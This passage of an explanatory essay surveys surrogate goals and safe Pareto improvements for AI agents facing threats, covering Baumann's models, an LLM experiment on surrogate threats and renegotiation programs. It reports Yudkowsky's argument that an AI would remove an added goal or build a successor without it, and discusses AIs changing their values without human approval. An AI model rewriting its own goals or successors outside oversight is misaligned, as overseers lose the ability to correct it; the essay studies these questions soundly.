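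*q* × *T* × P(*s* > *o*).

The drawback is that a threatener with a cheaper threat can drive a harder bargain. Using Nash's bargaining solution, Baumann puts the expected extra concession at

α/2 × E[max(*s* − *o*, 0)],

where α is the credibility of the threat, between 0 and 1.

In Baumann's worked case, *o* and *s* are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of *s* is higher by μ. If μ is 0, the threatener targets the surrogate half the time, and the extra concession is at most about 0.28. If μ is 2, the threatener targets the surrogate 92% of the time, but the extra concession can reach about 1.03. The main result is that the target can't make its bargaining loss arbitrarily small while keeping a high probability that threats go to the surrogate.

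How much this matters depends on *T*. Suppose the threatener follows through half the time. If *T* is 1, raising μ from 0 to 2 reduces the harm from executed threats by another 0.21 but increases the target's concessions by up to 0.74, which may leave the target worse off. If *T* is 100, the same change reduces the harm by 21, with the same increase in concessions. So private information seems a weak objection where the harm is astronomical, and Baumann also thinks it plausible that a large *T* would justify the extra concessions.

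The threatener may know roughly how people respond to death threats but have little idea how Alice would respond to a threat about platinum. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) shows that a cautious threatener might then still threaten the original goal unless the surrogate looks much more vulnerable. In one example, the threatener's utility is 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is the vulnerability of the goal it threatens, so threatening a goal with almost no vulnerability is disastrous, while extra vulnerability at the high end adds little. If the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability precisely, but its estimate for the surrogate could easily be wrong by a factor of seven either way, Baumann's formula implies that it will switch only when the surrogate's median vulnerability is at least about seven times the original's. Baumann says it isn't clear whether real situations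 are like this.

Credibility is a harder problem because it conflicts with the requirement that the surrogate goal not interfere with anything else. Observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. If Alice keeps avoiding danger, she evidently cares about survival. But if her surrogate goal never affects her behaviour, observers see no sign that she has it, and threateners will keep targeting what she visibly cares about. She could spend some resources on preventing spheres to show that she has the goal, though by her original values this is a waste. Baumann would prefer AIs whose goals are transparent to everyone, which may be possible for some designs but not for an AI whose workings nobody can interpret.

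### Whether an agent would keep the goal

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an essay about AI outcomes worse than everyone's quick death, Yudkowsky independently considered a similar device and concluded that it would not work. An AI with an exact description of what people value also has the information needed to find the worst possible world. An extorter could use that information, and so could the AI itself if an error reversed the sign of its goals. The apparent remedy is to add a term to the AI's utility function so that the worst possible event is a particular meaningless number appearing on a piece of paper. Extorters would then threaten to write the number, and an AI with its sign reversed would fill the universe with harmless paper.

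Yudkowsky objects that the AI would want to remove the added term. Agents normally have reason to preserve their goals, but here nobody would write the number if the AI didn't hate it. The AI's best way to prevent that is therefore to stop caring about the number, or to build a successor that doesn't care. Alice has the same reason to drop her aversion to spheres. Baumann notes that she might also adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first.

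Baumann replies that Alice can commit to keeping her new values, for instance by caring intrinsically about retaining them. It is unclear how to implement this, since blocking all further changes would also block ones she may later have good reason to make. Baumann thinks UDT agents don't have this problem. A UDT agent takes threats about spheres seriously if that is the best policy by its original values, so it has no added goal to delete. This seems right, but the policy is demanding. The agent must hand over real resources to prevent something it knows to be harmless, and the threatener must be confident that it will.

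Yudkowsky also suggests a possible repair, which is to choose an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the AI can't prevent it just by ceasing to care about it. The added term would need a weight that made the AI spend a little effort on prevention without neglecting everything else. This sacrifices some of Baumann's non-interference, although the visible effort might help to convince threateners that the goal is real. For an early AI with limited tasks, Yudkowsky prefers to leave out any full description of human values, especially the parts about fates worse than death. This is little help for an AI whose purpose is to prevent suffering, because it has to represent suffering to prevent it.

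DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, partly because an agent that expects protection later may demand more in the meantime. DiGiovanni (2026) still treated this as only a "maybe" in November 2026, in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*. Developers could also block surrogate goals by accident. Under a seemingly prudent rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval, an AI that survived a war between AIs that wiped out humanity could not get approval to adopt a surrogate goal.

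### Threateners out of contact

Bob can tell Alice what he will do, and she can tell him about the sphere. An acausal threatener has to infer her surrogate goal, which is harder because the goal is arbitrary. A distant civilisation might guess that many others hate suffering, but it would have no reason to think of a 42.82 cm sphere unless it modelled Alice in particular. Baumann raises a related problem for agents who want to use the same surrogate goal but can't communicate. They may need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to choose it without discussion.

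One possible remedy is an indirect surrogate goal, in which Alice cares about whatever surrogate goal she would choose if she could work out all the details. But the threatener must then be able to work out which goal that is. If it can't, it may threaten Alice's original goal instead.

A dormant goal is also harder to use without contact, because no message arrives to trigger it and the agent would have to recognise a threat in its own reasoning about distant agents. The agent would also have to care about spheres wherever they are, since the threatener would make them in its own territory. These difficulties may not rule out surrogate goals. Acausal extortion already requires the threatener to infer how the target will respond to threats, and a threatener that can do that might also discover the surrogate goal. The problem is greatest with threateners that rely on cruder guesses about what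 civilisations in general care about.

### An experiment with language models

The first experiments on surrogate goals appeared in April 2026, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to get language models to respond to a harmless threat as they would to a harmful one. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model would give in.

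The researchers first had to get the models to respond sensibly to threats by default. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. They therefore told the models to yield to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, so the behaviour they were trying to reproduce came partly from their own instructions.

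They compared four methods:

- a simple prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning (further training) on examples that pair surrogate threats with suitable responses, such as the model's own responses to the matching ordinary threats
- a three-step method, which detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the matching ordinary threat, and asks the model to respond to the translation
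- the three-step method with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Each of the three steps runs in a separate context, so the model responds without the information that the real threat was only to burn money. The researchers worried that a model with this information would be less likely to give in, because it could infer that the user would come to no harm. Alice is likewise tempted not to give in if she remembers why she started to care about spheres.

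Fine-tuning came closest to reproducing the ordinary responses, and the three-step method was a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. To check for interference with other behaviour, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method shifted behaviour by about 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning shifted it by about 9%. The simple prompt shifted it by a little over 5% when models reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when they didn't. The three-step method has a built-in advantage on this test because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question.

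Newer models have replaced those in the study, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused the translation step so often that the three-step method gave answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5 was also the only model the researchers fine-tuned, so the comparison between the two best methods is rough. The scenarios were simple, with an obvious surrogate for each threat and only two possible responses. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the right response is much harder to identify when a threat involves a third party or the target can take countermeasures.

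Oesterheld and colleagues tested only how the target responds to threats. They say that a surrogate goal must be credible to work, but they did not test whether a threatener would believe in one, and none of their threats was acausal. Their agents also aimed to treat surrogate and ordinary threats equally, which would leave a threatener indifferent between them. Making an agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats could change that, but it could backfire if a threatener overlooked the surrogate goal. A threatener that inspected a three-step agent would find a model with no aversion to burning money, inside a program that makes it respond as if it had one. That could satisfy DiGiovanni's condition of concession equivalence if the threatener trusted that nobody would switch the program off.

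## How safe Pareto improvements would limit the damage when bargaining fails

A surrogate goal makes a failed threat harmless without much changing what the threatener demands or how willing the target is to concede. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) extend this idea to bargaining in general. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. The improvement is "safe" if it holds regardless of which strategies the agents would otherwise have used.

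DiGiovanni puts this formally. Let *p* be the list of programs the agents will follow, where a program is a strategy that can depend on the other agents' strategies. An SPI is a transformation *f* such that, for every *p* in some set *P* and every agent *i*,

*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*),

where *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff. The agents can agree to *f* while they are still unsure which programs they will use. They may not know how a successor will bargain, for example, or what they will want themselves after more thought. The guarantee covers only the strategies in *P*, so a larger *P* makes for a stronger claim.

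### Playing through representatives

Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the first formal version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, published in full in 2022. In their model, each player sends a representative to play a game and trusts the representative's skill. By default, the players tell their representatives to do their best. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players could give other instructions that are certain to leave everyone at least as well off as the default would, even if they can't put probabilities on what the representatives will do.

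This is possible if the new game is a copy of the old one with milder outcomes. Suppose the players forbid guns and tell their representatives to treat water pistols as they would have treated guns. A representative who would have threatened to shoot someone now threatens to squirt them, and one who would have refused to give in still refuses. As a result, someone gets wet in each case where someone would have been shot. For this to hold, the players need to assume only that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way, and that they disregard options that are always worse than some other option.

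Safe Pareto improvements are attractive because they don't require anyone to predict who will give in. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls predicting which equilibrium players will reach an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem, so a remedy that relied on such a prediction would be fragile.

The instructions can also replace the fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two parties who would by default go to war over territory. They could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. In a similar proposal, AIs honour the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though an imperfect one.

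### Keeping the demands and changing the fallback

In another of DiGiovanni's examples, agents A and B negotiate over the values of a superintelligent successor. A demands a 50% share for its values, whatever happens. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device.

Now suppose each agent wraps its strategy in a renegotiation program. If the other side isn't using such a program, the agent behaves exactly as before. If the other side is using one, the agent still makes its original demand, but when the demands clash, it proposes that both sides attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. If the proposals match, both sides follow them.

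A and B still disagree about what is fair, and they still fight. They have agreed only that a fight without a doomsday device is better than one with it. This is much easier than agreeing on a formula for dividing the successor's values, as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions require. Because the demands stay the same, neither side has given up bargaining power. Lower demands would make an agent easier to exploit, and higher ones would make conflict more likely.

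A promise to back down when demands clash would invite the other side to demand more, as in a commitment race. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, waiting to see the other side's demand before choosing one's own has the same effect. A renegotiation program can avoid this by offering the fallback only to a counterpart that demands no more than it would have without the offer.

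### What each agent can secure

An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off if everyone adopts it, but each agent must also want to adopt it. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this in a model where two players simultaneously submit programs that can read each other's source code. Each player picks the program that does best given its beliefs about which program the other will submit, and those beliefs may be wrong.

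In their main example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both principals get 0. If each assistant thinks the other will probably yield to a stubborn demand, both insist on their favourite slot and there is no meeting. Renegotiation programs could switch to slot 3 whenever this happens.

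The first result is that each player weakly prefers to use some renegotiation program, provided it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. This means that a counterpart that doesn't end up renegotiating with it must treat it as if it had submitted its original program. The renegotiation program then makes no difference against such a counterpart, and it does at least as well as the original against one that accepts the same fallback. The model assumes that players who are indifferent will renegotiate.

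But there may be many fallbacks, and the players may disagree about which to use. In the territorial dispute, A might accept only a lottery based on the odds of winning the war, while B insists on a coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it could recreate the original conflict as a conflict over which fallback to use.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each player announce a set of fallbacks it would accept, and each set can depend on the other player's. If the sets overlap, a rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. If they don't, the original outcome stands.

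An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a player can safely add improvements to its set if they give the other player no more than the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. The other player then has nothing extra to gain at the first player's expense, and so no reason to take a harder line. If both players are certain that the other won't respond by taking a harder line, both are willing to extend their sets in this way, and each gets at least its own lowest efficient payoff.

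In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1, which is better than 0. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each principal 2 on average, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. A better proof from the same assumptions couldn't guarantee it either, because DiGiovanni and colleagues show that some beliefs allowed by those assumptions leave players with no incentive to go further.

In the running example, the target's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome is −10, which it gets by conceding. The guarantee would therefore limit its loss from a failed threat to 10 instead of 100. If the threat were of astronomical suffering, this might prevent most of the harm. The guarantee would help less against an agent that wanted suffering for its own sake, because outcomes with a great deal of suffering could then be efficient.

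### A flaw in the published algorithm

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda reports a problem with the algorithm behind the second result. The algorithm offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the right general type of program, however aggressively that program renegotiates. A counterpart therefore risks little by bargaining harder.

Suppose the second assistant in the scheduling game could settle for the coin toss, worth 2, or insist on slot 2, worth 3 if the other assistant gives way. If failure means no meeting, insisting is the better choice only when its chance of success is above 2/3. If slot 3 is always available as a fallback, insisting is better whenever that chance is above 1/2.

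The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the flaw undermines the reason for believing one of them, that the other player won't respond by taking a harder line. The likely repair is to withdraw the fallback from counterparts that take a harder line in response. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed formally that it works. The argument also depends on agents responding to detailed information about each other, but they may respond to something cruder, such as whether a counterpart uses SPIs at all. An agent that doesn't use SPIs might then demand more from every agent that does.

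### Whether safer conflict would mean higher demands

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and agents protected by an SPI might do the same. Suppose an agent is bargaining over a resource worth 100. Demanding 50 carries a 10% chance of a clash, and demanding 60 carries a 20% chance. If a clash costs the agent 100, the lower demand is better, with an expected payoff of 35 rather than 28. If an SPI makes clashes costless, the expected payoffs become 45 and 48, so the agent prefers to demand 60. Any counterpart that doesn't use the SPI now faces twice the risk of a real conflict.

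Vojta Kovarik developed this objection in a 2021 critique, which the Center on Long-Term Risk includes in its list of writings on surrogate goals and SPIs. In Kovarik's example, bandits rob caravans. A caravan facing real weapons gets 3 if it gives in and −2 if it resists. It gets 4 if it gives in to mock weapons, which it has promised to treat as real, and 9 if it resists them. Once more than half of the bandits have switched to mock weapons, merchants do best by ordering their caravans to always resist. Bandits who foresee this will keep their real weapons. Merchants who send out more aggressive caravans may also drive scrupulous ones out of business.

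A defender of surrogate goals replied that the caravan should make a stronger promise, to resist only as often as it would if all weapons were real, and that bandits should accept mock weapons only in return for this promise. Kovarik agreed that this would work but had no idea how people could make such a promise, since a world in which nobody had thought of mock weapons might have a quite different history. Kovarik found such a promise more realistic for a very powerful AI.

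Another reply was that the parties could hire lawyers and bind themselves by contract to pay the lawyers according to the results of the mock conflict. The lawyers would then bargain as hard as ever, even if they knew their clients didn't care about mock injuries. This seems a good answer for a single dispute, although clients might still choose more aggressive lawyers because the stakes had fallen. Overall, Kovarik thought SPIs would sometimes work but would mostly achieve what contracts and some transparency already do.

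DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that a counterpart might insist on before joining an SPI:

- **Participation independence:** the agent makes the same demands as it would if the counterpart hadn't joined.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't join.

The agent in the numerical example could satisfy participation independence by demanding 60 from everyone. The counterpart would then lose nothing by joining, because it would face a demand for 60 either way. But the agent would violate foreknowledge independence, because it would have demanded only 50 if it hadn't been counting on the SPI. In the 2025 model, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough. DiGiovanni says the argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider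 it important. One advantage of requiring it is that an SPI that attracts no partners does no harm, because it hasn't changed anyone's demands.

### Other reasons to opt out

Late in 2026, a post listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk set out three reasons why an agent might expect to do better by refusing an SPI: the incentive to make higher demands, the selection problem, and the chance to signal aggressiveness. An agent might signal aggressiveness by visibly leaving itself exposed to the full harm of conflict, hoping that others will concede more, like a driver in a game of Chicken who refuses to wear a seat belt. The post also examines when each obstacle can be overcome.

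Oesterheld has raised a different difficulty, the "justification gap". In the delegation model, an SPI is better than telling the representatives to play the original game, but this doesn't show that it is better than other instructions. The target in the running example concedes half the time, so it expects to lose 50 from executed threats and 5 from concessions. An SPI that makes executed threats harmless reduces the total from 55 to 5. But if the target could instead commit to always refusing, and the threatener responded by making no threat, the target would lose nothing.

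In response, DiGiovanni proposes looking for transformations that improve on any program an agent might choose, including one that always refuses. The 2025 paper aims to do this, so it doesn't need to single out one default. An agent that prefers to refuse can put that policy inside a renegotiation program and still benefit if the policy leads to conflict. This seems the right approach, but it relies on the same beliefs about punishment that the flaw in the algorithm puts in doubt.

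### The case for working on SPIs now

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably discover and use SPIs without help, since SPIs benefit everyone, but doesn't consider the probability overwhelming. Early AIs or their developers could make crude commitments that rule SPIs out, or remove other agents' incentives to take part. Given how much is at stake, DiGiovanni thinks that making the use of SPIs even modestly more likely is worthwhile.

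Some precautions would be easy to take. For example, a rule against unapproved changes of values could include an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available to ask. DiGiovanni also plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they understand SPIs when given material about them. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) proposes a workflow for these tests and a rough standard for an unambiguous failure. It is unclear how much we could learn about later AIs from the results, and models may clearly fail on only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

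A sceptic could accept all this and still prefer to work on foundational problems in decision theory and game theory. If people solve those problems, AIs may work out SPIs or something better for themselves, and if they don't, adding SPIs by hand may be hopeless. One reply is that SPIs may depend on subtle features of an AI's design that nobody would think to preserve without studying them. That is plausible, but a longer list of concrete cases would make it more persuasive.

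The field is still small, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* announced a four-week online course for August, partly to find people to hire. In the plans for 2027, published in November, DiGiovanni thinks transformative AIs will most likely be better placed than people to implement SPIs, because they will be better at making commitments. The priority is therefore to keep that option open for them. DiGiovanni adds that inattention at the leading AI companies makes it more likely that somebody will close it off.

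### Agents that can only infer each other's commitments

One participant in the discussion of Kovarik's critique had mainly seen surrogate goals proposed for an acausal setting, in which a single dominant AI pursues humanity's values and may have to coordinate with distant civilisations. The formal results on SPIs don't cover that setting. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each program can read the other's source code precisely and check whether the other is a renegotiation program. They leave weaker forms of transparency to future work. Neither their paper nor the 2026 agenda analyses agents that never make contact.

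The model does resemble the acausal case in one way, since the players choose their programs without first seeing each other's. An agent that could predict a distant program accurately enough might be able to use the prediction in place of the source code. But according to DiGiovanni, agents in the 2025 framework must be able to verify how a commitment would have responded to other commitments. Otherwise, an agent that offers a milder fallback can't tell whether its counterpart has raised its demands because of the offer. A distant target would therefore have to infer both what the threatener demands and what it would have demanded from a target that made no such offer.

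The 2025 argument also assumes that each agent treats its own choice as negligible evidence about what the others will choose, or ignores such evidence, as a CDT agent does. This is an obstacle because acausal extortion is most likely to work on agents that do neither. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core of the argument still holds when agents don't commit independently, but this still needs checking. The agenda largely leaves it to future AI research assistants to work out how AIs' attitudes to decision theory affect their incentives to use SPIs.

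Surrogate goals may need less verification. DiGiovanni suggests that if an AI has a surrogate goal and full control over the bargaining, counterparts might only have to check that its goals have changed, without working out what it would have done otherwise. A threatener with no contact with the AI would still have to discover the surrogate goal, which is arbitrary, by inference alone.
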